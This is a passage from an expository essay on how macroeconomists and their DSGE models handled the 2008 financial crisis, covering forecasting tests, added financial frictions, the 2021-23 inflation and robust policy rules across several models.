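Like Kocherlakota, Christiano and colleagues say that modellers concentrated on other frictions because finance had seemed to matter little in earlier recessions. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 did only minor damage to the wider American economy, and the trouble at savings and loan associations stayed local. When researchers did put financial frictions into DSGE models, the effects were small. The evidence from past recessions is reasonable, though it comes only from the United States and Western Europe. The small effects are less persuasive because researchers had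 mostly measured them with linear equations and data from calm years, which could show that finance mattered little in ordinary times but not that it would matter little in a panic.

### Helping officials respond

In his Minneapolis Fed essay, Narayana Kocherlakota wrote that macroeconomists, himself included, had "failed the country, and indeed the world." In September 2008 central bankers desperately needed a systematic plan for dealing with fast-changing events, and macroeconomics could not provide one. He thought economists had let policymakers down well before that, by not giving them rules that would have kept them out of such a situation. Colander and colleagues complained that when the crisis came, economists put their standard models aside and offered common sense instead. They thought common sense was useful but a poor substitute for a model that allowed for exceptional times.

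Lucas considered the policy response in those same months a success. After Lehman failed, the Fed put enough cash into the banking system to raise commercial banks' reserves from $50 billion to about $800 billion by the end of the year. Bernanke and Mishkin, who helped direct the response, had built and taught the kind of model that critics were calling useless. But Lucas said policymakers also drew on Keynes's writing from the 1930s and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's from the 1960s. Krugman and Caballero credited research on financial instability, most of which came from the periphery of the field. Neither they nor Lucas gave the standard DSGE model a leading part in the rescue.

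Cochrane went further and denied that modern macroeconomics had much influence in Washington. He wrote that government agencies still forecast output by adding up demand from consumers, investors and the government, so any bad ideas that had led to bad policy were old Keynesian ones. He overstated his case, but FRB/US, the model behind Mishkin's simulations, was indeed not a DSGE model.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about government spending. With the Fed's interest rate at zero, Krugman wanted the government to borrow and spend. Cochrane answered with Robert Barro's Ricardian equivalence theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, spending paid for by borrowing has no more effect than spending paid for by taxes, because people foresee the taxes that will repay the debt and save to meet them. Cochrane granted that the assumptions are false, but he valued the theorem because anyone who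 thinks borrowing makes a difference has to say which assumption fails. For example, people might want to borrow more than lenders allow, or they might care little about the taxes their children will pay.

This is one of the best defences of an idealization in the dispute, but it was of limited use to officials. Cochrane thought that correcting one of the assumptions, about the form taxes take, most likely made the effect of deficit spending negative, while Krugman expected the effect to be strongly positive. Officials could learn from the theorem what to measure, but those who had to decide within weeks didn't have time to do so.

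### Too much confidence

In 2003, as Krugman reminded his readers, Lucas told the American Economic Association that the "central problem of depression-prevention has been solved". Lucas later argued that nobody can forecast a crash, but that does not excuse this claim. Two decades of mild recessions were some evidence for it. Models in which no bank could fail were no evidence, because they would have looked equally reassuring whether or not the danger had passed.

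Caballero thought that economists who worked with the core models had begun to mistake precision about the model's world for precision about the real one. His example was s in the three equations above, the number that governs how readily people shift their spending over time. Economists estimate it from studies of individuals, settle on a narrow range, and expect everyone else to use that range when modelling the whole economy's supply of savings. But much of the world's saving at the time depended on decisions by Chinese officials and the rulers of Gulf states, which studies of households could not describe. Caballero was happy to keep the simplest model as a benchmark, but he worried that small refinements to it would persuade policymakers that a small change in policy could prevent the next crisis.

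Colander and colleagues made a similar criticism of the models that banks used to manage risk, which are not DSGE models. The models' numerical precision gave what they call an illusion of control to people who had not built them and could not see their weak points. Economists had estimated the models on data from calm periods, and banks took the results as a reason to borrow more. Each user also assumed that other investors would carry on as before. In October 1987 many investors were following automated strategies of selling when prices fell, which could protect one investor but not a whole market of investors who relied on them. After a small decline they all tried to sell at once, and American share prices fell by about 20% in a day.

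Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, described another way that unjustified confidence spreads. In *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer 2020), he calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the actual economy without enough scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) quotes his account of how this happens. An economist, Q, proves that a conclusion X follows from certain assumptions. Other people start writing that "Q shows that X", and readers come to regard X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic objects to the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that everyone must take X seriously until data refute it. People then accept X by default, although nobody has offered evidence for it. The first reply borrows from Friedman but leaves out his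 demand that a theory predict well.

*Bank liquidity and equity* (2015), which draws on Pfleiderer's argument, offers an example from the debate over how far regulators should limit bank borrowing. Banks fund themselves mostly with debt and very little with their shareholders' money. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that this mix doesn't affect a firm's value in an idealized market. In *Liquid-claim production, risk management, and bank capital structure*, DeAngelo and Stulz (2013) added one realistic feature, people's willingness to pay extra for deposits and other claims they can quickly turn into cash. Banks create such claims by borrowing, so in this model it is best for them to borrow heavily. To isolate the effect, DeAngelo and Stulz left out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest inside the bank.

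The model is respectable as theory, and it exposes a real gap in the older theorem, which gives no value to ready cash. But DeAngelo and Stulz also drew conclusions about actual banks, writing that heavy borrowing does not necessarily cause systemic risk and that limiting it makes it harder for regulated banks to compete with shadow banks. Davis Polk, an American law firm, eagerly took up the model in the policy debate, and *Bank liquidity and equity* objects that nobody had first checked it against reality. Regulators limit borrowing largely because insured depositors have little reason to watch what their bank does, and because managers and shareholders can profit from gambles whose losses fall on others. The model leaves out both problems, so it cannot show that the limits are too strict. It becomes a chameleon when a defender uses it to argue for looser rules, then says it is only a model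 when someone points out the omission.

If Colander and colleagues are right, something similar happened before the crisis. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had proved that people in a highly stylized economy can insure away all uncertainty, provided there are enough contracts that pay out in different circumstances. Many economists concluded that any new kind of derivative, a contract whose value depends on some other asset, could only do good, and hardly anyone tested this. A more realistic model might not have cured the overconfidence. Colander and colleagues warn that better risk models may strengthen the illusion of control, because users trust them more.

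### Was elegance to blame?

Krugman accepted that politics and the chance of Wall Street jobs had influenced economists, but he mostly blamed their desire for an elegant theory that explained everything. Cochrane replied that economists had too little mathematics. He wrote that macroeconomists had spent thirty years trying to add the flaws and frictions Krugman asked for, but that such models are extremely hard to solve. He argued that giving up equations would only make it easier to believe that a conclusion follows from its premises when it doesn't.

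The models that central banks used do not fit Krugman's explanation very well, because a model with fourteen equations and seven kinds of shock is not beautiful. Stiglitz compared the way economists kept adding features to the work of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose followers kept adding circles to the planets' orbits to save the theory that everything goes round the Earth. Most bankers and regulators also missed the crisis and overlooked the shadow banks, and probably few of them were influenced by the beauty of DSGE models.

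Krugman could answer that theory had shaped what these people believed. He says Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed until 2006, rejected calls to rein in subprime lending largely because he trusted modern financial economics. When Raghuram Rajan warned a 2005 conference in Greenspan's honour that the financial system was taking dangerous risks, almost everyone there mocked him. Krugman's answer is plausible, but it concerns overconfidence in free markets, which people can have without any mathematics. Rajan taught at the University of Chicago, whose economists were Krugman's main target.

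David Colander also answered Krugman on his own, in *How Economists Got It Wrong*. He agreed that the profession had failed but blamed how economists used mathematical models and what universities rewarded. Academics advance by publishing articles, and an obvious point is not enough for an article, so even economists with common sense learn to hide it. Graduate programmes had also dropped nearly all their courses on the history of economic thought, so students no longer read Henry Thornton or Walter Bagehot, who wrote perceptively about financial crises in the nineteenth century and considered them inevitable. The best economists of that period kept theory separate from policy advice, which they thought also required history and judgment. Colander complained that their modern successors admit in private that the economy is too complex for their models but do not put warning labels on the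 models.

Quiggin (2010), in *Beauty ≠ Truth?*, took Krugman's side, but much of his explanation also concerns academic careers. Adding one twist to the standard model is hard enough to show off an academic's valuable skills but easy enough to finish. The next economist then starts from the standard model again, without the earlier twist, so the improvements never build up. Quiggin wanted economists to combine them, even if they had to use rough relationships that fitted the data but could not be derived from individual choices.

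Caballero doubted that combining frictions within DSGE models would work, because making the rest of the model more realistic would make its account of people less realistic. Each new friction gives the people in the model a harder problem, and modellers assume that those people still solve it. In a very simple economy, that assumption may be tolerable. But in a model full of frictions, rational expectations require ordinary households to understand how the entire economy fits together, when most real people understand little beyond their own work and surroundings.

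Quiggin's and Colander's explanations seem closer to the truth than the idea that economists had a weakness for beauty. Idealization explains why the models failed to represent a crisis, but not why economists kept idealized assumptions when they had other models available. Slow computers and the habits of academic publishing explain much of that choice. Missing data are only a partial excuse. Few people had good figures on shadow banks, but anyone could have studied the crises in Asia and Argentina.

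### What the economists came to agree on

Despite the insults of 2009, the two sides came to agree on several points over the following decade. Christiano and colleagues, who defended DSGE models, called the charge that the models had failed to signal the danger "correct". Krugman, Kocherlakota and Stiglitz all wanted finance at the centre of macroeconomics, and by 2018 many DSGE modellers were working on it. Hardly anyone still judged a model by whether it could predict the exact date of a crisis, although Colander and colleagues hoped for early-warning indicators and Stiglitz would have welcomed predictions if anyone could make them. None of the critics asked for models without idealizations.

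Economists continued to disagree about whether to repair the DSGE approach or give it a smaller role. Christiano and colleagues argue that its assumptions are at least explicit, so anyone can attack them, while an economist who relies on several small models has to combine their results by private judgment. Caballero wanted much broader exploration, and policies that would hold up under great uncertainty. Stiglitz wanted to start again from different foundations, and Blanchard later proposed keeping several kinds of model for different purposes.

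Even Christiano and colleagues, who defend DSGE models, describe those of financial crises as still in their infancy. In the model behind their example, everybody knows what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is, which they find implausible for an event that occurs two or three times a century.

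## Did the repaired models do better?

Before the crisis, DSGE models' good reputation for forecasting rested on studies, such as Smets and Wouters's, that compared them with rival methods. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, checked whether the forecasts were good in themselves or only better than those of poor rivals.

### Forecasting in calm years

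Edge and Gürkaynak tested how well the Smets–Wouters model would have forecast the economy in real time between 1992 and 2004. Statistical agencies revise their figures for output and prices, so the two economists re-estimated the model for each forecast by the Federal Reserve's staff, using only the figures available when the staff completed it. They then compared the model's forecasts with the staff's and with those of the kind of statistical model that Smets and Wouters had used. Judged by root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, the Smets–Wouters model did about as well as the staff and often better, except on inflation in the very near future.

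But all three sets of forecasts were poor. Beyond the current quarter, the DSGE model's inflation forecasts accounted for practically none of the variation in actual inflation, and its growth forecasts accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in growth. The staff's forecasts accounted for about half the variation in the current quarter's inflation but very little of the next quarter's. When the DSGE model forecast inflation six quarters ahead, its typical error was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. A forecast of 2% therefore meant inflation would probably be between 0.2% and 3.8%, which is little help to a central bank.

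Predicting the same number every time worked about as well as any of the three methods. The comparison slightly favors this rule because the number was the period's actual average, which nobody knew in advance.

Edge and Gürkaynak did not count any of this against the DSGE model. If a central bank sees inflation coming and raises interest rates enough to stop it, the only movements left in inflation are the ones it didn't foresee. Similarly, a good thermostat leaves no predictable pattern in a room's temperature, however well an engineer understands the boiler. A correct model of an economy with a vigilant central bank would therefore forecast inflation badly, as would a wrong model that treats inflation as a constant plus random noise. Forecasting results from the calm years couldn't show which model was right, so the DSGE models' success against their rivals in those years was weak evidence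 as well.

Some economists still proposed using the DSGE forecast as the benchmark for other methods to beat. In *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) tested the Smets–Wouters model against several simple statistical models and found that no single method was best and that all of the methods made systematic errors.

### Forecasting around recessions

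Recessions give forecasters more to predict. In *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, Wieland and Wolters (2010) studied the five American recessions from 1980 to 2008–09 with six models: three small New Keynesian models, a version of the Smets–Wouters model, a larger DSGE model from the Federal Reserve, and a statistical model. They too used only data available at the time. The table gives typical errors for output growth between the end of 2007 and the third quarter of 2009, in percentage points at an annual rate. The professional forecasts are the average from a quarterly survey.

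| Quarters ahead | Professional forecasters | Smets–Wouters model | Statistical model | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 1.94 | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 4.81 | 4.95 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 4.11 | 4.89 | 5.05 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 5.35 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 5.39 | 5.85 | 5.61 | 5.62 |

Professional forecasters predicted the current quarter much more accurately than the models did, but had almost no advantage a year ahead. In the third quarter of 2008, they expected growth to slow at the end of the year and then pick up, while the models predicted no downturn. After Lehman failed, the professionals cut their forecasts drastically. The models' forecasts did not change, because their data stopped at the previous quarter.

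Delayed data explain only part of the gap. Wieland and Wolters also ran the models starting from the professionals' estimate of the current quarter. This reduced the Smets–Wouters model's error one quarter ahead from 4.81 to 4.24 but made practically no difference further ahead. Even with an accurate starting point, the models had no mechanism to prolong the slump.

The models did better once recovery was near. From the second quarter of 2009, several of them predicted the upturn about as well as professional forecasters did. In late 2001, the Fed's staff and the surveyed forecasters expected the recession to deepen, while the Smets–Wouters model correctly predicted a recovery. These successes are some evidence in the models' favor, but the economy in such a model always returns to normal, so its forecasts are bound to look good when the real economy recovers.

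No structural model consistently forecast best across the five recessions, and the average forecast of all six was usually close to the best. Separately, Wolters found that DSGE models overstate the uncertainty around their central forecasts. So economists' overconfidence before 2008 probably didn't come from models giving too narrow a range of outcomes.

### Adding a financial friction

Most critics wanted finance added first. A common way to do this is to attach the financial accelerator of the 1990s to a model like Smets and Wouters's. The modeller starts by tracking firms' net worth, which is the market value of their machines and buildings minus their debts. Profits add to it and losses reduce it, so a bad year leaves firms weaker in the next one.

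Net worth then determines how much more firms pay to borrow than the safe interest rate. In simplified form, the equation for this lending spread is:

spread = c(q + k − n) + z

q is the price of capital goods, k is the quantity that firms own, and n is their net worth, all as percentage differences from their normal levels. The sum in brackets rises when firms depend more on borrowed money, and c measures how strongly lenders react to this. The last term, z, is a shock that makes lenders more cautious for reasons outside the model.

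Finally, the modeller makes investment depend on the spread. Firms buy capital only if they expect it to earn at least the safe interest rate plus the spread. When the spread widens, they buy less, which sets off the accelerator's loop of falling asset prices and net worth.

Suppose firms own capital worth 100, owe 50, and face a c of 0.05. If the price of capital drops by 2%, their assets are worth 98 and their net worth is 48, so the ratio of assets to net worth rises by about 2% and the spread widens by 0.1 percentage points. If the wider spread lowers the price of capital by another 0.5%, each round of decline is a quarter the size of the one before, and the price falls by about 2.7% in total instead of 2%.

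The friction also lets the modeller use a new source of data. The gap between what companies and the government pay to borrow is visible every day, but the first estimate of a quarter's output appears about a month after the quarter ends. A model that includes this gap can register a panic in the bond market before the statistics show the fall in output.

Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2015), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, tested a model of this kind built only from components that economists had before the crisis. They gave it data up to the third quarter of 2008, along with interest rates and lending spreads for the fourth. The model predicted a sharp fall in economic activity and a long but fairly modest decline in inflation, which is roughly what happened.

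The inflation result mattered because several prominent economists had said that no existing DSGE model could explain why inflation fell so little in such a deep slump. In the three-equation model, with k, the response of inflation to output, at 0.1 as before, an output gap of −6% lowers inflation by more than 11 points at an annual rate. With k at 0.01, which is closer to many modern estimates, inflation falls by about 1.2 points. When prices are that sticky, a firm setting its price in early 2009 would look beyond the slump to years in which it expected its costs to recover.

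This is good evidence against Stiglitz's claim that such a crisis could not occur under the core assumptions of DSGE models. Economists could have had a model that turned a financial shock into a deep recession, but the shock had to come first. Del Negro and colleagues started their forecast after lending spreads had jumped, and in the equation, much of a jump like that comes from z, which the model does not explain. The repair made the model better at representing a crisis and perhaps at guiding the response, but not at predicting when one would start. The test also benefited from hindsight, since by 2015 economists knew which friction to add.

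### Choosing a model in advance

A forecaster in 2006 did not have that hindsight. *Dynamic prediction pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2016) compared forecasts of growth and inflation from two DSGE models, one with financial frictions and one without, from 1992 to 2011. The model with frictions forecast better when financial markets were in distress and worse when they were calm.

The more realistic model did better in the crisis but worse in quiet years, probably because its financial friction reacts to movements in lending spreads that have little bearing on output in quiet times. An economist who picked the model with the better recent record would have dropped the friction just before the crisis and, choosing again in 2009, would have kept it for the quiet years that followed.

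Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide averaged the two models' forecasts instead of choosing between them, and let the weight on each model change over time with its performance. They explained on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that the world changes and models that worked well in some periods may fail in others.

Even a small weight on the model with frictions can matter. Suppose that model gives a deep slump a chance of 1 in 20, and the model without frictions gives it 1 in 1,000. If a forecaster puts a tenth of the weight on the model with frictions, the combined chance is about 1 in 170, roughly six times what the model without frictions gives alone. But the weights respond to performance, so they may shift only after trouble has started, and no weighting helps if every model in the pool lacks the mechanism behind the next crisis.

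### Unequal households

Better forecasts cannot show which mechanism is right. Christiano and colleagues point out that many DSGE models fit the national statistics equally well but have different policy implications. They want economists to use data on individual households and firms to choose among the models.

The representative agent fits household data badly. Many families have almost no cash, including some that own a house or have retirement savings they cannot easily spend. If three in ten households spend any extra money at once, a payment of $1,000 to every household quickly raises spending by an average of at least $300 per household. A representative household that plans over an infinite life would spread the money out, spending perhaps $10 more each quarter.

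Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante built such differences into a heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) model in *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018). In the older models, a cut in interest rates raises consumption almost entirely because the household chooses to spend sooner. In theirs, that direct effect is small because a family with no savings and no easy credit cannot spend sooner. About four-fifths of the rise in consumption comes indirectly, as firms hire more people and pay them more. A central bank that relies on such a model has to consider much more closely how firms and the government respond to a rate cut.

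This major change in the models' policy implications came from removing an idealization that many economists had considered harmless. But Moll later argued that removing it made another idealization, rational expectations, much harder to defend. In a model with unequal households, wages and interest rates depend on how wealth is spread across the population. Households with rational expectations therefore have to forecast how that distribution will change, along with everyone's response to it. Economists find this very hard to calculate even with powerful computers, and ordinary families don't attempt it. People are more likely to forecast wages and interest rates directly, from their own experience or from the news.

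Moll's objection bears out Caballero's worry that making the rest of a DSGE model more realistic makes its account of people less so. Moll wants economists to replace rational expectations with something simpler and closer to what surveys find, which would make the models both more realistic and easier to solve. But the replacement is hard to choose, because there is only one way to be fully rational within a given model and there are countless ways to fall short of it. A rule fitted to past behaviour may also break down when policy changes, as Lucas warned.

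### Models without optimizers

Agent-based models make a more complete break. The modeller writes rules for a large number of artificial households, firms and banks, and a computer simulates what happens when they trade. No agent solves for the best plan, and the modeller does not look for prices that make everyone's plans compatible. Firms can go bankrupt and leave their suppliers and lenders with losses.

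Sceptics had long objected that agent-based models have so many adjustable rules that they can reproduce any pattern without being able to predict. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), by Sebastian Poledna and colleagues, tested this objection by simulating the Austrian economy with millions of agents. The model's parameters came from national accounts, census data and tables of what each industry buys from the others, and its firms forecast with simple statistical rules. It competed successfully with standard statistical and DSGE models at forecasting the main national aggregates in periods outside the data used to set it up.

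The result weakens the sceptics' objection, since a model that could only reproduce the past would forecast badly, but it does not show that the agents' rules are right. As Edge and Gürkaynak found, quite different models can produce similar forecast errors in ordinary years, and matching DSGE models is a modest achievement if both do little better than a constant. The stronger argument for agent-based models is their detail. Poledna and colleagues also used theirs to estimate how lockdowns would affect the Austrian economy, a task for which a model with one kind of firm is poorly suited.

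### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2010 Edge and Gürkaynak predicted that the next generation of DSGE models would include a financial sector and a floor under interest rates, and would therefore explain the last recession better. They thought the real test would be whether those models could explain the first business cycle after they were created. VoxEU's *Macroeconomic model comparisons and forecast competitions* likewise argued that economists should test whether new models forecast better rather than assume that they do.

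The pandemic tested the repaired models. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades. Factories and ports could not keep up as people switched their spending from services to goods, governments had sent households large payments, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy and food prices. In December 2021 the typical Fed policymaker still expected inflation of 2.6% over the following year on the Fed's preferred measure, but it was nearly 6%. Those projections combined judgment with the results of several models, so DSGE models were not solely responsible for the error.

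The repairs of the previous decade helped little, and one may have made the models worse. A low k explains why inflation fell so little in 2009, but it also makes rapid inflation hard to produce. In the three-equation model with k at 0.01, strong demand would have to push output about 31% above normal to raise inflation by six points at an annual rate. Output rose nowhere near that much. A modeller can still reproduce the surge by adding large outside shocks to prices, which is how the older models dealt with finance. The alternative is a curved relationship between demand and inflation, in which inflation barely responds when firms have spare capacity and responds strongly when they run out. A straight-line model fitted mainly to years of low inflation would miss the steep part of the curve.

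In 2023 Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard published an influential explanation of the surge. They used a small set of equations for wages, prices and expected inflation rather than a full DSGE model, and attributed most of the early rise to energy, food and shortages of particular goods. An overheated job market contributed little at first but became more important later.

The New York Fed's DSGE model, which includes financial frictions, also misjudged how the episode would end. In June 2022 it gave an 80% chance of a "hard landing", meaning that at some point in the next ten quarters output would be more than 1% lower than a year earlier. The Fed raised its interest rate above 5%, yet output kept growing while inflation fell. One miss at 80% is weak evidence against the model, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong one time in five. But for policymakers, the model was no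 better a guide to this recovery than its predecessors had been to the collapse of 2008.

Some of the repairs proved useful again. The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in March 2020, so only models with a floor on interest rates could represent its position. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender whose long-term bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. The new models of bank runs describe that kind of failure well, although most were written with shadow banks in mind.

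Adding the mechanism that models lacked in the last crisis therefore protects economists from being surprised by the same kind of shock again, which is useful because bank runs and near-zero interest rates do recur. It protects them much less against other kinds of shock. Adding every mechanism they can think of wouldn't solve the problem either, because additions can have drawbacks. The financial friction made forecasts worse in calm years, and unequal households made rational expectations harder to believe. Before the pandemic, few economists would have accepted such drawbacks to include a shortage of computer chips, which in 2021 slowed car production and helped raise US used-car prices by more than a third.

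## How do economists choose policy when they trust no single model?

A central bank has to set its interest rate every month or two, even when economists don't know what its models are missing. The models of 2008 lacked banks, and the repaired ones could not explain the inflation of 2021, so policymakers have good reason to expect the next set to fail too. Economists have several methods for choosing a policy anyway. Most are older than the financial crisis, but central banks and regulators have relied on some of them much more since.

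### Different models for different jobs

The least technical response is to use different models for different purposes. Blanchard (2018), in *On the future of macroeconomic models*, argued that economists need five kinds. Foundational models, such as Paul Samuelson's model of how successive generations can provide for their old age, make a deep theoretical point. With DSGE models, economists add one or two distortions to a core that most of them accept and explore the effects on the whole economy. Policy models have to fit the data and reproduce the effects of past policies, even if nobody can derive every equation from individual choices. Toy models, such as the three equations above, give a quick first answer. Forecasting models only have to forecast well.

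On this view, a toy model can be useful even if it forecasts badly, and so can a forecasting model that contains no economics. Blanchard thought attempts to merge these different kinds of model had done harm. For example, modellers had given firms arbitrary adjustment costs just to make a DSGE model respond as slowly as the real economy, which made the model a less convincing account of how firms behave.

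The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts* that Blanchard's own argument left only four useful kinds of model. Blanchard had conceded that the core of current DSGE models, including its equations for how households spend and firms set prices, was too unrealistic to be the best starting point. DeLong concluded that economists should stop using DSGE models until someone can write down a better core that is still solvable. This goes too far for models used only to explore mechanisms, since a false core can still show that a mechanism is possible, but it is a fair objection to using DSGE models for policy advice.

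Economists outside universities already divided the work this way. The Cleveland Fed's *Macroeconomic models, forecasting, and policymaking* reports that the Federal Reserve built its first large policy model in the late 1960s and never gave up models of that type. *Mapping types of macromodel to types of macro user* (Wren-Lewis, 2020) found that governments and private firms use many kinds of model, while academics mostly confine themselves to those with fully consistent theory. DSGE models were no longer new by 2020, so their newness could not explain the difference, and Wren-Lewis argued that the other kinds must have advantages of their own.

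One advantage of policy models is speed. Simon Wren-Lewis, who has built both policy and DSGE models, wrote in *Vines and Willis on the future of macroeconomics* (2021), a post on his blog Mainly Macro, that an economist can put a new idea into a policy model in a week. Adding it to a DSGE model takes much longer, because every other equation has to remain consistent with it. He also argued that policy models describe the world better, since anyone can take a DSGE model's equations one by one and add whatever terms improve their fit. That argument is weaker, because extra terms nearly always improve the fit to past data but may not improve predictions. In Central Banking's *Economics 2024*, a survey of central banks, models that mix theory with looser statistical relationships were still the most common choice for the main forecast. Few of the banks' main models included unequal households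 or nonlinear relationships, two of the most discussed repairs.

A division of labour does not help when two models disagree about the same decision. If the policy model implies that the bank should raise its rate and the DSGE model implies that it should wait, the list of five kinds contains no rule for choosing between them.

### Testing one rule in many models

Economists can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right. This applies robustness analysis to advice instead of to a theorem, and economists were doing it well before the crisis. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) used five models of the American economy that differed in how quickly output and inflation respond to interest rates. They found the best rule of a given form for one model, then simulated a different model with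 the central bank still using that rule. They measured the loss, a weighted sum of how much inflation and output vary, and compared it with the loss from the best simple rule for the second model.

Rules that respond only to inflation forecasts did badly in this test, though some central bankers had hoped they would stabilise output. One rule, tuned to John Taylor's 1993 model for a policymaker who put some weight on output, roughly tripled the loss in two of the other models. Others led to multiple equilibria, in which inflation can rise merely because people expect it to.

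Levin and his co-authors then looked for a rule that worked in all five models. They chose one that changes the interest rate each quarter by 0.4 times the gap between forecast inflation and its target, plus 0.4 times the output gap. If the bank expects inflation of 3% in a year, against a target of 2%, and output is 1% below normal, the two terms cancel and the rate stays the same. For policymakers who gave output a third as much weight as inflation, or the same weight, the rule's loss in each model was at most about 20% above that of the best simple rule for that model. For those who gave output three times the weight, it was up to 48% above.

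The method expanded after the crisis. *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2009) introduced a shared collection of about two dozen models that anyone could run on the same software. The collection is now the IMFS's *Macroeconomic Model Data Base* and has more than 160 models. Researchers have added many that include a financial sector. *New Methods for Macro-Financial Model Comparison and Policy Analysis* (Wieland, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2016) attributes these additions partly to criticism of macroeconomics after the crisis.

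Taylor and Wieland's first test included Taylor's 1993 model and the Smets–Wouters model of 2007. The two models predict nearly the same effects from a surprise rise in interest rates, but their best policy rules are very different. Rules with two terms respond to inflation and the output gap. Rules with three terms also respond to the previous interest rate, and rules with four terms also respond to the previous output gap. The table shows the extra loss from using a rule that was not designed specifically for the economy it governs. Taylor and Wieland express this loss as the increase in the standard deviation of inflation, in percentage points, that would be equally bad. These results are for a central bank that cares equally about inflation and output.

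| Rule designed for | Economy follows | Two terms | Three terms | Four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's model | Smets–Wouters | 0.17 | 5.41 | 7.18 |
| Smets–Wouters | Taylor's model | 0.86 | 3.20 | 2.71 |
| Average of three models | Smets–Wouters | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of three models | Taylor's model | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

A loss of 7.18 points would be disastrous for a central bank with a 2% target. The best four-term rule for the Smets–Wouters model responds almost entirely to changes in the output gap, while the best one for Taylor's model responds to the gap's level. A central bank following the Smets–Wouters rule would hardly react to output that was far below normal but no longer falling.

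The table compares each rule with the best rule that has the same number of terms, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using fewer terms. Compared with the best four-term rule for the Smets–Wouters economy, the two-term rule from Taylor's model does 1.53 points worse, still far better than the four-term rule from Taylor's model, which does 7.18 points worse. When rules from the Smets–Wouters model are used in Taylor's model, the two-term rule does 2.64 points worse than the best four-term rule and the four-term rule does 2.71 points worse, so the simpler rule is barely better. The four-term rule designed for the average of the models, which include a third by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans, does better than both. But Taylor and Wieland tested it on the same models they had used to design it, an advantage it would not have in a real economy.

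The results also depend on which models an economist includes. In the five older models, rules that moved the interest rate gradually performed well. In the 2009 test, gradual rules designed for a single model performed badly, although Taylor's model was in both sets. A rule that is robust across today's models may fail in a new one. All five of the older models also assumed rational expectations, so their agreement didn't show how the rules would perform if people forecast badly.

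Dück and Verona, in *Monetary policy rules*, tested rules in 29 models of the United States and nine of the euro area. The rule that did best across the models responded less to inflation and output growth than the models' individual best rules did on average. They therefore advise central banks that are unsure of their models to react with more restraint. Hecker, Jang and colleagues, in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, reached a similar conclusion about the extra capital that regulators make banks build up in good times, and estimated that insuring against the wrong model requires only a moderate sacrifice. But Dück and Verona acknowledge that their models derive from some of the same earlier models and share a methodological core. The 29 U.S. models therefore provide much less evidence than 29 independent models would.

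Economists also have to decide how much weight to give each model. The usual Bayesian method assumes that one of the models is true and gradually shifts the weight towards it. Deák, Levine and Mirza (2025) instead weight models by how well they forecast, and assume that all of them are misspecified but that each may be useful at different times. This assumption is more realistic, though the weights may shift too late, as with the forecast averages discussed above.

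### Distrusting the model you have

A central bank may have only one usable model and still suspect that it is wrong. Engineers who design aircraft control systems face a similar problem, because no aircraft behaves exactly as its equations predict. In the 1990s, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began adapting the engineers' method, robust control, to economics. The policymaker treats the model as an approximation, considers other models close to it, and looks for a policy that does well even in the worst of them.

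One version gives each policy a score, and the policymaker picks the policy with the lowest:

score = T log E[exp(L/T)]

L is the loss, E[ ] is the average over all outcomes possible under the model, and log is the natural logarithm. The exponential makes large losses count for much more than small ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of loss. T measures trust in the model. When T is very large, the score is the expected loss. As T shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the worst loss possible under the model.

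Suppose the model puts the chance of a financial crisis at 2% in any year. Policy A loses 1 in a normal year and 50 in a crisis. Policy B, which might require banks to hold more capital, loses 2 in a normal year but only 10 in a crisis.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a normal year | 1 | 2 |
| Loss in a crisis | 50 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.16 |
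| Score with T = 10 | 10 × log(0.98e^0.1 + 0.02e^5) ≈ 14.0 | 10 × log(0.98e^0.2 + 0.02e^1) ≈ 2.2 |

Expected loss slightly favours A, but the robust score strongly favours B.

The formula has a second interpretation that is easier to judge. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on the method, describes a decision maker who deliberately tilts the probabilities against himself. This is like facing an opponent who can change the chance of a crisis to make the chosen policy look bad, but who incurs a penalty, scaled by T, for every departure from the model. When T is 10, the opponent would raise the chance of a crisis from 2% to 73% under A, but only to about 4% under B, where a crisis does less harm.

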